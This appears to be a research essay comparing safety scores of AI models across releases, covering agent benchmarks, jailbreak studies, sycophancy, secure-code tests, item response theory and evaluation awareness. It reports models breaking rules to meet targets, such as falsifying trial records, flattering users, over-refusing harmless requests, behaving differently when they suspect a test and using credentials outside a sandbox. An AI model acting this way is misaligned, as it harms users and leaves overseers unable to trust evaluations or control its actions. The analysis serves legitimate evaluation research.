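A regulator deciding whether a model is safe enough to release needs to estimate how much harm it would do. Differential progress can't provide that estimate, because a model may be far safer than others of equal capability and still be too dangerous. A raw safety score isn't enough either, unless the regulator also knows what the model can do when it fails.

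## Is each new model safer than the one it replaces?

One can compare a model with its successor by giving both the same safety test and seeing which does better. This doesn't require a good measure of capability, as adjusting for capability would. Customers also need to know which model does better before they upgrade.

The comparison removes differences between developers. Suppose each developer has its own starting level aᵢ:

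safety score = aᵢ + b × capability + c × safety work + error

The starting level covers whatever stays the same from one release to the next, such as a company's lasting policy on what its models should refuse. Subtracting the old model's score from the new one's gives

change in safety = b × change in capability + c × change in safety work + change in error

and aᵢ cancels out. Using identical test items also removes much of the luck in choosing them, since a scenario that trips up most models counts against both.

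Comparing a model with its predecessor doesn't control for capability, because the successor is nearly always more capable. Its size, training data and safety training have usually changed too. Either greater capability or better safety work could therefore explain a higher score. A lower score is more informative, because if scores on a test depended only on capability and rose with it, a more capable successor would do worse only by chance.

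### Trends across many developers

Large studies often report how safety changes with release date without comparing each model with its predecessor. For example, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* reports a rank correlation of −0.61 between violation rate and release date across all 72 models. The correlation was weaker within each group, at −0.40 for the 26 proprietary models and −0.46 for the 46 open ones.

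One likely reason newer models look safer is the mix of models. The 17 Llama-family models build on Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.2, which came out in 2024. Their violation rates averaged 81%, and none was below 60%. The seven Claude models, from the 2025 and 2026 generations, averaged 13.5%. These two families would make newer models look safer even if neither developer had improved. Within families, violations fell consistently with release date for Claude and GPT but less clearly for Gemini and Qwen.

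Some of the improvement within families also came with more refusals of harmless instructions. The rank correlation between violations and these refusals was −0.89 among the seven Claude models and −0.82 among the seven Gemini models. Claude Opus 4.6 refused a third of the harmless instructions. A model that understood requests better should make fewer mistakes of both kinds, so this pattern looks more like the result of a stricter policy than of greater capability.

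The robot study also fitted a mixed-effects model to 45 open models from four families:

violation rate = constant + b₁ × size + b₂ × date + family intercept + error

Each family's intercept is how far all its models lie above or below the general level. The analysis treats these intercepts as random draws and estimates their variance from the data. This analysis produced the earlier figure of 13 percentage points fewer violations per standard deviation of release date. A model one standard deviation larger (on a logarithmic scale) had a violation rate 10.5 points lower. The estimated variance between families was zero. The study takes this as a sign that size and recency explain most of the differences between the open families, but calls the result only suggestive because there were only four families.

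Including family intercepts doesn't guarantee a comparison of each model with its relatives. The method in effect subtracts a share θ of the family's average from each model's values, where

θ = 1 − √(σ²/(σ² + nσ_f²)).

Here σ² is the variance of the error, n is the number of models in the family and σ_f² is the variance of the family intercepts. When θ = 1, the analysis uses only differences within families. If the intercepts varied as much as the error and a family had 11 models, θ would be 0.71. If the estimated variance of the intercepts is zero, θ is zero and the analysis is an ordinary regression that ignores family.

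The 13-point effect of release date therefore mixes changes within families with differences between them. A separate fixed intercept for each family would have isolated the changes within families, though still with one slope for all of them. The analysis also leaves out Claude, GPT and Gemini because their developers don't disclose model sizes.

### How one developer can create a trend

The mix of developers in a comparison can greatly affect its safety results. In *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (2025), a safety benchmark from the testing company Giskard, every Anthropic model resisted more than 75% of jailbreaks. Every Google model except Gemini 3.0 Pro resisted fewer than 50%, and some only 27%. Model size had no meaningful correlation with resistance.

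Suppose developer A's models always resist 80% of jailbreaks and developer B's always resist 40%. If a panel's ten older models include two from A and eight from B, they average 48%. If its ten newer models include six from A and four from B, they average 64%. The industry seems to have improved by 16 points, although neither developer has. Giving each developer equal weight in both periods would remove the false trend, since both averages would be 60%.

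The reverse can also happen. If B alone raises its models from 40% to 70%, the equally weighted average rises from 60% to 75%, and a reader might mistake one company's improvement for an industry-wide one. Gemini 3.0 Pro's departure from Google's earlier results could create the same impression on a chart ordered by release date. Giskard's *Choosing safer LLMs*, a notice for a July webinar, reports that Phare now covers 71 models and that the gap between providers is widening, which makes the average depend more on the mix of providers.

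Phare also compares flagship models with their predecessors from about 18 months earlier, including GPT-5 with GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of the newest flagships was significantly more factual than its predecessor, although they were much better at complex reasoning. Giskard's *In-depth Analysis*, which covers more than 50 models, finds that recent models are generally safer but have not steadily improved in factuality or in resisting misinformation.

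*State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, reaches a similar conclusion about jailbreaks from a chart that plots models' robustness against their GPQA scores. More capable models are slightly more robust, but the large gains come from companies' deliberate investment in extra training or in separate classifiers that look for harmful exchanges. Because these classifiers are separate from the model, they can make a product safer without making the model itself safer.

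### Nine upgrades on the same scenarios

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) directly compares models from nine families with their predecessors. All of them ran through the same 40 scenarios in ODCV-Bench, one of the agent benchmarks from the third section. Each scenario tempts an agent to break a rule to reach a performance target. In one, a clinical trial needs 50 eligible patients, but the records contain only 30, and the agent has permission to edit the records.

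Every scenario has two versions, one that orders the agent to reach the target and one that only makes the target attractive, so each model has up to 80 runs. Four AI models grade the runs from 0 to 5, but none grades its own runs. A run counts as misconduct if its median grade is 3 or more.

| Family | Versions | Misconduct, old | Misconduct, new | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
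| Grok | 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 (+11.3 to +34.8) |
| GPT | 5.1 to 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 (+4.9 to +26.2) |
| Qwen, small | 3-30B to 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 (−11.8 to +21.2) |
| Kimi K2 | 0905 to 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 (−11.2 to +15.0) |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 (−3.9 to 0.0) |
| GLM | 4.6 to 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 (−20.0 to +9.3) |
| MiniMax M | 2 to 2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 (−15.0 to +1.8) |
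| Qwen, large | 3-Max to 3.6-Max | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 (−22.3 to +9.6) |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 to 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 (−26.0 to +2.3) |

Misconduct fell in five families and rose in four, with an average rise of 1.3 points. Seven of the nine changes could be noise, so the five-to-four split means little. The rises for Grok and GPT are harder to attribute to noise. If no family had really changed, we would expect fewer than one interval to exclude zero for every two studies of this size, but here two do, both by a wide margin.

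The new models compare better with their predecessors on the average grade, which also reflects how serious the misconduct was, than on the misconduct rate alone. The average grade clearly improved for GLM (falling from 1.96 to 0.92), MiniMax and Gemini Pro, and clearly worsened only for Grok (rising from 1.56 to 2.56). The misconduct rate clearly worsened in two cases and clearly improved in none.

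GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 could recognise most of their violations as unethical but had committed them anyway under pressure to meet a target. When they later graded their own misconduct runs, GPT-5.5 judged 14 of 17 unethical and Grok 4.20 judged 46 of 49 unethical. Being better at recognising wrongdoing would therefore not have been enough to prevent most of these failures.

Li and colleagues also compared models of different sizes from the same generation, whose training methods should be more alike. The larger gpt-oss model, with 120 billion parameters, misbehaved in ten runs where the 20-billion version behaved well, and the reverse happened in four, a difference that could be chance. The larger Qwen3.6 model behaved well in 13 runs where the smaller one misbehaved, and the reverse happened in one. Extra size seems to have helped Qwen and, if anything, hurt gpt-oss. In some of its failures,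 the larger gpt-oss model inspected its tools more closely and found settings that let it reach the target dishonestly.

The benchmark has only 40 artificial scenarios, and AI models do all the grading. The model pairs also skip some releases. Claude Opus 4.5 misbehaved in 1.3% of runs on this benchmark and Opus 4.7 in none, but Opus 4.6 misbehaved in 12% of runs in the same team's review of agent benchmarks. If the two studies graded misbehavior the same way, comparing 4.5 with 4.7 misses a temporary rise.

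### Reversals in Gemma and Gemini

Testing more than two generations can show whether a decline lasts. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) tested four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open models. An automated search developed jailbreaks against each model, and another AI model judged whether the answers were harmful. The tested models also grew from 7 billion to 31 billion parameters.

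| Gemma generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed after the search | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Attacks that succeed with the same starting prompts | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

Mitra gave all four models the same 400 prompts before any search, so the second row compares the generations on identical items. The items in the first row differ between models because the search adapts to each one. Gemma 3 did worst and Gemma 4 best in both rows.

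Mitra ran the search three times per model, and every run against Gemma 3 had a higher success rate than every run against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. The differences aren't statistically significant, because three runs per model are too few. When two models are compared, their six runs can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and two of those completely separate the high runs from the low ones, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/20, or 0.10. A larger judge also confirmed only 34 of 46 answers that the original judge had called harmful.

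The overall rate combines categories that moved in opposite directions. From Gemma 2 to Gemma 4, the attack success rate fell from 47% to 2% on cybercrime prompts but rose from 17% to 53% on misinformation prompts, so it is unclear whether someone mainly worried about misinformation should prefer the newer model. Gemma 3 was the first generation to handle images, and Mitra suggests that the change in architecture may have disrupted its safety training. Other possible explanations are different training data and greater capability, which may give an attacker more to exploit.

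Google's commercial Gemini models show a similar reversal on sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) tested eight Gemini models on the same 350 prompts, which included false claims, requests for praise and unethical plans. A judge scored sycophancy from 1 to 5, where 5 is the worst. Without any special instructions, the average score rose from 1.90 in generation 2.0 to 2.64 in generation 2.5, then fell to 2.01 in generation 3.0.

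The mix of models affects comparisons between generations even within one company's products. Generation 2.0 in this study had no Pro model, while generation 3.0 had two Pro variants and no Flash-Lite. Comparing only the standard Flash models avoids most of this problem. Averaged over Keough's three sets of instructions, their scores were 1.43, 1.71 and 1.53, so the rise and partial recovery remain but are smaller.

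The effect of size also reversed. In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than Flash (1.94 versus 1.71), but in generation 3.0 it was slightly less so (1.46 versus 1.53). Keough didn't have access to the training methods and couldn't explain the change.

A short instruction to put truth ahead of agreement lowered average sycophancy across all the models from 2.21 to 1.16, a larger effect than either change of generation had. A developer or user can therefore change this score a great deal without training a more capable model.

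The judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was also one of the models under test. An outside judge scored every generation about half a point lower, which suggests that favouritism didn't create the reversal. A bigger concern is that the judge's scores correlated at only 0.23 with human raters' scores on 73 responses. The raters were the author and people close to him, so they aren't a reliable standard either.

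Other evaluations also show both improvements and regressions. Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *ForesightSafety Bench* that attacks on basic safety succeeded much less often against Gemini 3 Flash than against Gemini 2.5 Flash. But they found that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version optimised for long reasoning, was less safe on several measures than the ordinary DeepSeek-V3.2. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* also identifies safety regressions in Anthropic's results for those models and comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

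### Human ratings of old and new models

Most of these studies rely on AI judges, but *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) used human annotators. The researchers gave the same 726 prompts to four models and their successors, all of which accept images as well as text. The annotators, who didn't know which model had written each response, gave 82,256 harm ratings.

| Older and newer model | Attack success, older | Attack success, newer |
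|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 19% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 | 9% | 19% |
| Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large | 62% | 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus and Qwen Omni | 39% | 34% |

The two safer families got worse, and the two less safe ones improved. The newer GPT and the newer Claude both refused outright far less often than their predecessors. A developer may reduce refusals because customers find them annoying, and the model may then give some harmful answers as a result. In that case the safety score falls because of a product decision, even if greater capability helps the model recognise dangerous requests.

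The number of annotators fell from 17 to 12 between rounds, and the group itself changed. But if the second group had merely been stricter, all four families should have looked worse, and Pixtral improved. A larger worry is that the paper's main text gives much lower rates for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 than the appendix table, which is the source of the figures above. By the main text's rates, GPT and Claude worsened even more, Pixtral still improved and Qwen hardly changed.

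The pairs also differ in what they compare. GPT-5 is a later generation than GPT-4o, but Pixtral Large is a bigger model than Pixtral 12B, so the improvement in the Pixtral family may have more to do with size than with release date.

### Code that works and code that is secure

Computer code offers the best chance to measure capability and safety together, because one can test the same program for both. A functional test checks whether the program does its job, and a security test checks whether it withstands a harmful input. The functionality-security gap is

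gap = share of programs that work − share that work and are secure.

With one attempt per task, the gap is the share of programs that work but are insecure. If 80% of a model's programs work and 55% are both working and secure, the gap is 25 points. In the agent tests, an incompetent model can look safe. The measure avoids this problem because a program that doesn't work earns no credit for security.

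Cannavale and colleagues (2026) introduced the gap in *Smarter, but Not Safer*. They tested four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama on CWEval, a benchmark of 119 programming tasks. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, which builds on their work, reports that the gap narrowed significantly for GPT (from 36.0 to 14.4 points) and for Claude, but not for Llama. The earlier paper's title is therefore too pessimistic about GPT and Claude.

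*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (October 2026) uses the earlier study's tasks to test 32 models from seven families. The earlier study covered only one of these families, OpenAI's GPT. Each model wrote 100 programs per task, 380,800 in total. The table shows how the gap changed from the first flagship model to the second and third. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Family | Second release against first | Third release against first |
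|---|---|---|
| Google | −6.5* | −2.7 |
| OpenAI | −20.5* | −17.5* |
| Qwen | +0.5 | −5.0* |
| DeepSeek | −1.1 | −9.4* |
| Z.ai | −1.4 | −4.6* |
| Moonshot | +0.5 | −3.7* |
| MiniMax | +1.0 | −5.6* |

In every family, newer models wrote more code that both worked and was secure, so they became safer in absolute terms. But no family closed the gap, which still ranged from 13 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

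The gap is a strict standard for a model whose code works more often. A simple identity shows why:

share working and secure = share working × (1 − share of working programs that are insecure)

Google's first model wrote working code 69% of the time, and its third did so 94% of the time. The published figures imply that about 44% of the first model's working programs were insecure, compared with 30% of the third model's. The share of programs that were both working and secure rose from about 38% to 66%.

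If working programs had remained as insecure as before, the share of programs that were both working and secure would have risen only to about 52%, and the gap would have grown from 31 points to 42. So about half of Google's 28-point gain in working, secure code came from code that worked more often, and half from fewer security flaws in working code. The second improvement is hard to see because the gap barely changed. This split is approximate because the tasks that only the newer model can solve may carry different security risks.

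The number of attempts also affects the result. If p of a model's n programs for a task pass, the chance that at least one of k random attempts passes is

1 − C(n − p, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. With five successes in 100 programs, a single attempt succeeds 5% of the time, but 50 attempts contain a success about 97% of the time. The measure with 50 attempts therefore mainly shows whether a model can solve a task securely at all.

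On this measure, the second releases of Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot had significantly wider gaps than the first, by 7.4, 4.2 and 3.6 points. They seem to have lost the ability to produce any secure solution to some tasks, although their single attempts were about as secure as before. All three recovered with the next release, so comparing only the oldest and newest models would have missed the decline.

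Some security flaws persist even though they are easy to avoid. Nearly every model writes code that copies users' text into log files without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge entries. Removing them takes one step, and these models can solve much harder programming problems, so lack of capability is an unlikely cause. The prompts didn't ask for secure code, and the models seem to write the simplest program that works.

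A newer model's more sophisticated approach can also introduce a flaw. For one search task, earlier flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek used a plain text search, but the newest ones use a more flexible kind that an attacker can overload. OpenAI's compact model GPT-5.6 Luna is also less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weaknesses the study examined closely.

Models with similar capability can still differ in security. DeepSeek V4 Flash writes working code almost as often as the larger V4 Pro, but with one attempt its gap is 5.9 points wider. A developer who looked only at functional scores would not see this difference.

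CWEval is older than most of these models, so some may have been trained on its tasks. That could exaggerate their progress, as can happen with any fixed test over time, but it doesn't explain the flaws that remain or return.

### What a reversal rules out

Safety scores in the Gemma and Gemini families fell with some upgrades and rose with others, while the models kept getting more capable. If the scores depended only on capability, and more capability always moved them in the same direction, every upgrade would have moved them that way, apart from noise. The reversals are therefore evidence against the strongest claim, that safety scores just track capability, at least on those tests.

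Capability alone could produce a reversal if its relationship to safety is curved. For example, models might first become more sycophantic as they learn what users want to hear, then less so as they get better at spotting false claims. But if capability were all that mattered, models from different developers should follow the same curve. On ODCV-Bench, misconduct clearly increased in GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20, while its average severity clearly decreased in Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are leading models from the same few months, so a single curve would have to turn very sharply to fit all three. If each developer had its own curve, something other than capability would have to explain why the curves differ.

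Greater capability can still raise a safety score that falls overall. For example, a score drops by 5 points if greater capability adds 10 and looser refusals subtract 15. The code results suggest that capability contributes to some gains, since a program has to work before it can count as both working and secure. When a score recovers, safety work isn't necessarily the cause. Gemma 4 also differs from Gemma 3 in size and training data, so attributing the recovery to safety training would require a design that separates the effects of these changes, such as difference-in-differences.

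The published reversals may also exaggerate how often models get less safe. A decline in a famous model makes a more interesting paper than another small improvement, and a researcher who finds nothing unusual may not publish. The ODCV-Bench and code studies are less prone to this bias because they report results for every family they tested. For anyone choosing a model, they suggest that newer code generators were safer over several releases, but that a single upgrade could improve or worsen safety.

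## Do safety scores mean the same for old and new models?

Comparing a model with its successor on identical prompts assumes that the prompts measure the same thing in both. A jailbreak that once took judgement to refuse may since have appeared in thousands of training examples. The newer model may then pass by recognising the prompt, in which case its higher score is weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar one.

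Safety scores mean the same for old and new models only if the test has what psychologists call measurement invariance. This means that two test-takers with the same level of the underlying trait have the same chance of passing each item, whichever group they come from. A 2024 model and a 2026 model that are equally strict about harmful requests should therefore refuse any particular request equally often. If they don't, score differences between old and new models combine differences in strictness with changes in how the test measures it.

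### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, offers a way to check this. It uses the same S-shaped curve as the Epoch Capabilities Index, but for single prompts instead of whole benchmarks. In the two-parameter version, the chance that a model passes an item is

P = σ(a × (θ − b)).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. "Ability" only means the model's standing on whatever the test rewards, so a model that refuses a lot has high ability on a test of refusals. As with the index, a model passes half the time when its ability equals the difficulty, and discrimination corresponds to the slope. If a is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty passes 88% of the time and a model one unit below passes 12%. If a is 0.5, they pass 62% and 38% of the time, so the item is much less useful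 for telling which model is stricter.

To check for invariance, an analyst looks for items that behave differently for newer models of equal standing, which psychologists call differential item functioning. The analyst first estimates every model's ability from a set of items that seem stable, and then fits another item's results with

log-odds of passing = aθ + d + g × new + h × θ × new

where "new" is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and d sets the item's difficulty for the older ones. If g isn't zero, the item has become easier or harder for newer models. If h isn't zero, its discrimination has changed.

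Suppose an item has a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 1. An older model with an ability of 0 passes it 18% of the time. If newer models with the same ability pass it 60% of the time, the item's difficulty for them has dropped to about −0.3. If 30 items in a 100-item test changed this way, the newer models would score about 12.5 points higher while doing no better on the other 70.

The method needs many models. With 60 older and 60 newer ones, it would reliably detect only pass-rate gaps of about 26 percentage points or more on an item that half of them pass. Testing thousands of items at the usual 5% significance level also produces hundreds of false alarms.

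It also has a blind spot that more data can't remove. If every item becomes easier for newer models by the same amount δ, then

a × (θ − (b − δ)) = a × ((θ + δ) − b),

so the results are the same as if the models' ability had risen by δ. Item response theory can find prompts that have changed relative to the others, but not a change that affects them all equally.

### More than one kind of safety

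*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) is the largest study of this kind for safety. It tested 192 chat models on eight benchmarks, from open models with a billion parameters to commercial GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok models. Five benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, TruthfulQA rewards true answers, and Health-ORSC covers health questions where the harm depends on context. The study kept 5,067 items after dropping those that every model passed or every model failed.

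They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately. For the 134 models with complete results, they then asked how many underlying factors could explain the pattern of correlations between the eight abilities. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted poorly. Two explained 69% and three explained 77%, and the researchers settled on three:

| Factor | Benchmarks | How they relate |
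|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end | HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89 with each other and at −0.67 to −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | almost unrelated to refusal strictness (0.01) |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC | correlate at 0.58 with each other; the factor correlates at 0.65 with refusal strictness |

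The third factor is less certain than the first two, since some of the statistical criteria indicate only two factors. None of the criteria indicates a single factor, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues firmly conclude that there are at least two. They also warn that the factors' names only summarise which benchmarks go together. Do-Not-Answer, for example, tests whether models refuse harmful requests, and it is not obvious why it should belong with truthfulness.

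Models that refuse more harmful requests therefore tend to refuse more harmless ones too, which affects any average of safety scores. A program that refused everything would score 100% on the five tests of harmful requests and 0% on OR-Bench-Hard, an average of 83%, much as always answering "unsafe" did well on R-Judge. If a developer's next model refuses more requests of both kinds, the average goes up because most of the tests count refusal as correct. With enough additional tests of harmless requests, the average would go down instead.

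The eight abilities correlate with each other at 0.10 on average, compared with 0.675 for the twelve capability benchmarks in the 2024 safetywashing study. By the earlier reliability formula, an average of the eight would have a reliability of about 0.47, against 0.96 for the capability average. A general capability score is therefore a reasonable summary of many tests, but a "general safety" score, at least on these eight abilities, depends mostly on which tests someone chose to include.

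The study doesn't correlate its scores with capability, but its results limit what those correlations could be. As with the agent benchmarks, two scores that each correlate with capability at r can't correlate with each other at less than 2r² − 1. HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard correlate at −0.67 or lower, so they can't both have a capabilities correlation above about 0.41. If one had a correlation of 0.8, the other's would have to be negative. So the two tests can't both just track capability.

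The study fitted one set of item difficulties and discriminations to models of all ages, without checking whether they hold equally for older and newer models. Others could run that check using the released responses. The study also makes it easier to retest old models on the same items as new ones. Three fixed tests of 25 items each, under 2% of the full set, ranked models on the three factors much as the full benchmarks did, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The researchers caution that these items may not stay informative for future models.

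### When most models refuse everything

Refusal tests become less useful for measuring progress once most models pass nearly every item. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) found in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* that 67 of 77 models scored above 95% on Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 hostile prompts that people wrote, and 19 did on HarmBench. A later model can be much stricter than the high scorers and gain only a point or two, so a chart of scores would show progress slowing even if it hadn't.

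Item response theory recovers some of the lost detail because it gives more weight to hard, discriminating items. An item's information about a model is a²P(1 − P), where a is the item's discrimination and P is the probability that the model responds safely. A prompt that a model refuses 99% of the time therefore carries about a twenty-fifth as much information as an equally discriminating one that it refuses half the time. On Anthropic Red Team, two models with scores of 95.7% and 99.9% differ by nearly five units of ability on a scale meant to have a standard deviation of about 1.

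These estimates are less precise than they look. One model failed 43 prompts and the other failed one, which is a real difference, but a single answer separates one failure from two. Spagliardi and colleagues found no model above 95% on three other benchmarks, including AIR-Bench 2024, so the models tested could still score higher on those.

### Published prompts and known risks

Developers train models on text from the internet, where most benchmarks are public. In their review of 210 safety benchmarks, Yu and colleagues point out that models may already have seen the test items during training. This contamination can affect safety tests differently from capability tests. To benefit from a leaked mathematics problem, a model has to remember the answer to that problem. On a refusal test, the right answer is always a refusal, so the model only has to recognise the prompt, or even just the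 benchmark's writing style.

If only some prompts leaked, they would become easier for newer models than other prompts that had been equally difficult, and a search for differential item functioning could find them. That search can't detect when a model has learned the style of the whole test, because every item becomes easier. New prompts written in a different style can help detect this. Most models did worse on the updated prompts of *AIR-BENCH Live* than on the 2024 set, which contamination would explain, but the new prompts may just have been harder.

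A developer can also train models to do well on a test without training on its items. Of the 210 benchmarks in the review, 170 (81%) test only known kinds of risk with triggers chosen in advance, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks, and just two look for unforeseen failures. Yu and colleagues invoke Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less useful once people make it their target. If developers train each generation more against the listed jailbreaks, its score on the list will rise faster than its resistance to unlisted attacks. Only 72 of the benchmarks (34%) state which risks they leave out, which makes this gap harder for readers to notice.

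Even if a test stays the same, the amount of harm behind a given score may change. The review found that 166 benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those justify the distinction. A newer model may therefore fail half as often but in worse ways, and most of the benchmarks would not show this.

What a safety score means also depends on how people use the model. For each type of harmful request, Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share that a model fails to refuse by how common that type is in real use. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 84.8% of prompts for sexual content. In a collection of real conversations, 0.05% of requests involved self-harm and 5.93% involved sexual content. Per 100,000 requests, that gives about 1 unrefused request for self-harm and about 900 for sexual content. (The paper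 reports about 120 for sexual content, which doesn't match its own formula.) If people ask newer models for different things, the number of harmful answers could rise or fall a lot even if refusal rates stay the same.

### Changing graders

Someone or something has to decide whether each answer is safe, and a change of grader can look like a change in the models. Suppose a grader flags 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. A model that gives unsafe answers 20% of the time will have a measured failure rate of

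0.90 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 22%.

If the benchmark switches to a grader that flags 70% of unsafe answers and 2% of safe ones, the measured rate of unsafe answers for the same model drops to 15.6%. Regrading the old model's stored answers with the new grader would reveal the difference.

Keeping the same grader doesn't fully solve the problem. If a later model gives unsafe answers only 1% of the time, the first grader will flag 5.9% of its answers. About 85% of those flagged answers will be safe, compared with 18% for the older model, so the later model's score will mostly reflect the grader's mistakes rather than unsafe answers.

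Some graders are also less consistent than others. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from the same models again, the verdict changed on a median of 2.8% of items on Do-Not-Answer, which uses a trained classifier to grade answers. On TruthfulQA, which grades answers by their similarity to reference answers, it changed on 25%.

Sometimes a model changes while its name stays the same. After two months, one commercial service's answers received different TruthfulQA verdicts on 33.6% of items, when ordinary variation for that service would have changed about 2%. A researcher who retested this "old" model to compare it with a new one would not have been testing the model people originally used.

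### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is potentially the most serious of these problems because it may grow with capability. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI has reported that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. A more capable model is more likely to notice signs of a test, such as inconsistent data or unrealistic tool responses.

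If models behave better when they suspect a test, greater capability will raise their safety scores without making them safer in use. In the equation from the first section, b would be above zero on the test but could be zero in use. A high capabilities correlation would then partly measure how well models recognise tests.

The size of the effect depends on whether a model's suspicion of being tested differs between testing and ordinary use. A model that suspected a test in nine cases out of ten in both settings would behave about the same in both, so its score would still be a good guide. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) calls a model evaluation-invariant if it behaves the same whether or not it believes it is in a test. Anthropic asks for this in its published principles for Claude. Under these principles, Claude may say that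 it suspects a test but should act as if the consequences may be real.

Item response theory can detect some of the behaviour changes that awareness might cause. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either on every prompt or only on certain prompts. One check flags improbable patterns, such as failing easy items but passing hard ones. It caught most of the runs where the model was selectively cautious but only about a third of those where it was cautious throughout, since a uniformly cautious model looks like an ordinary strict one. Comparing the result with an earlier ability estimate for the same model caught most of the rest.

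That second check needs a record of how the model normally behaves. A newly released model has no such record, and if it recognises every test, its later records will only show how it behaves in tests. The models in the experiment were also following an instruction, and the researchers don't claim that their checks would catch a model trained to evade them.

### From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's recent Claude Mythos models show how hard it can be to interpret a large improvement. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes the company's test of whether agents stay within their limits. An agent gets a routine task in a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts which files and networks it can reach. The researchers deliberately weaken the sandbox and leave something outside it that would help with the task.

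In this kind of test, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic said makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. In a UK government test, an early version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (AISI, 2026, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*).

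A simple calculation shows how much the suspicion could matter. Let s be the share of scenarios that the model treats as a test. Its measured rate is

measured rate = s × rate when suspicious + (1 − s) × rate otherwise.

In the worst case, the model never misbehaves when it is suspicious, so all of the 3.1% comes from the remaining scenarios:

| Share of scenarios the model treats as a test | Rate of outside use in the others, at worst |
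|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 43% | 5.4% |
| 80% | 16% |
| 92% | 39% |
| 96% | 78% |

Awareness alone could therefore explain the whole fall from 39%, but only if Mythos 5.2 treated at least 92% of the scenarios as tests and behaved perfectly in nearly all of those. The 96% figure is higher than that, but it comes from a different evaluation, and a model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is or change its behavior.

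The 43% in the table is closer to what the calculation requires. It comes from Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, in which an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined each transcript. A judge model then classified 43% of the transcripts as cases where awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. If the same share applied in the sandbox, the rate would be 5.4% even in the worst case, far below 39%. However, cheema objects that the system card gives almost no indication of how much the choices changed or in which direction.

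The audits of other Claude models also suggest that awareness isn't the main cause. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a Chinese news report, gives the rates of a more serious outcome, in which a model uses outside resources without reasonable grounds to think it may:

| Model | Unjustified outside use | Audits in which awareness shaped a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 25.8% | not given |
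| Mythos 5.1 | 12.7% | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.6% to 1.6% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 0.6% to 1.6% | 43% |

The range covers the newer models together. From Mythos 5.1 to Opus 5.5, unjustified use fell by at least 11 points, while awareness in the audits rose by only one point. Something besides awareness probably changed, unless awareness in the sandbox changed very differently from awareness in the audits.

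The newer models also still reached or tried to reach outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios. This is modest evidence that they weren't behaving well only because they were being tested, since a model doing that might have stayed inside. But such a model could also have worked out that looking around was harmless and that only using what it found would count against it.

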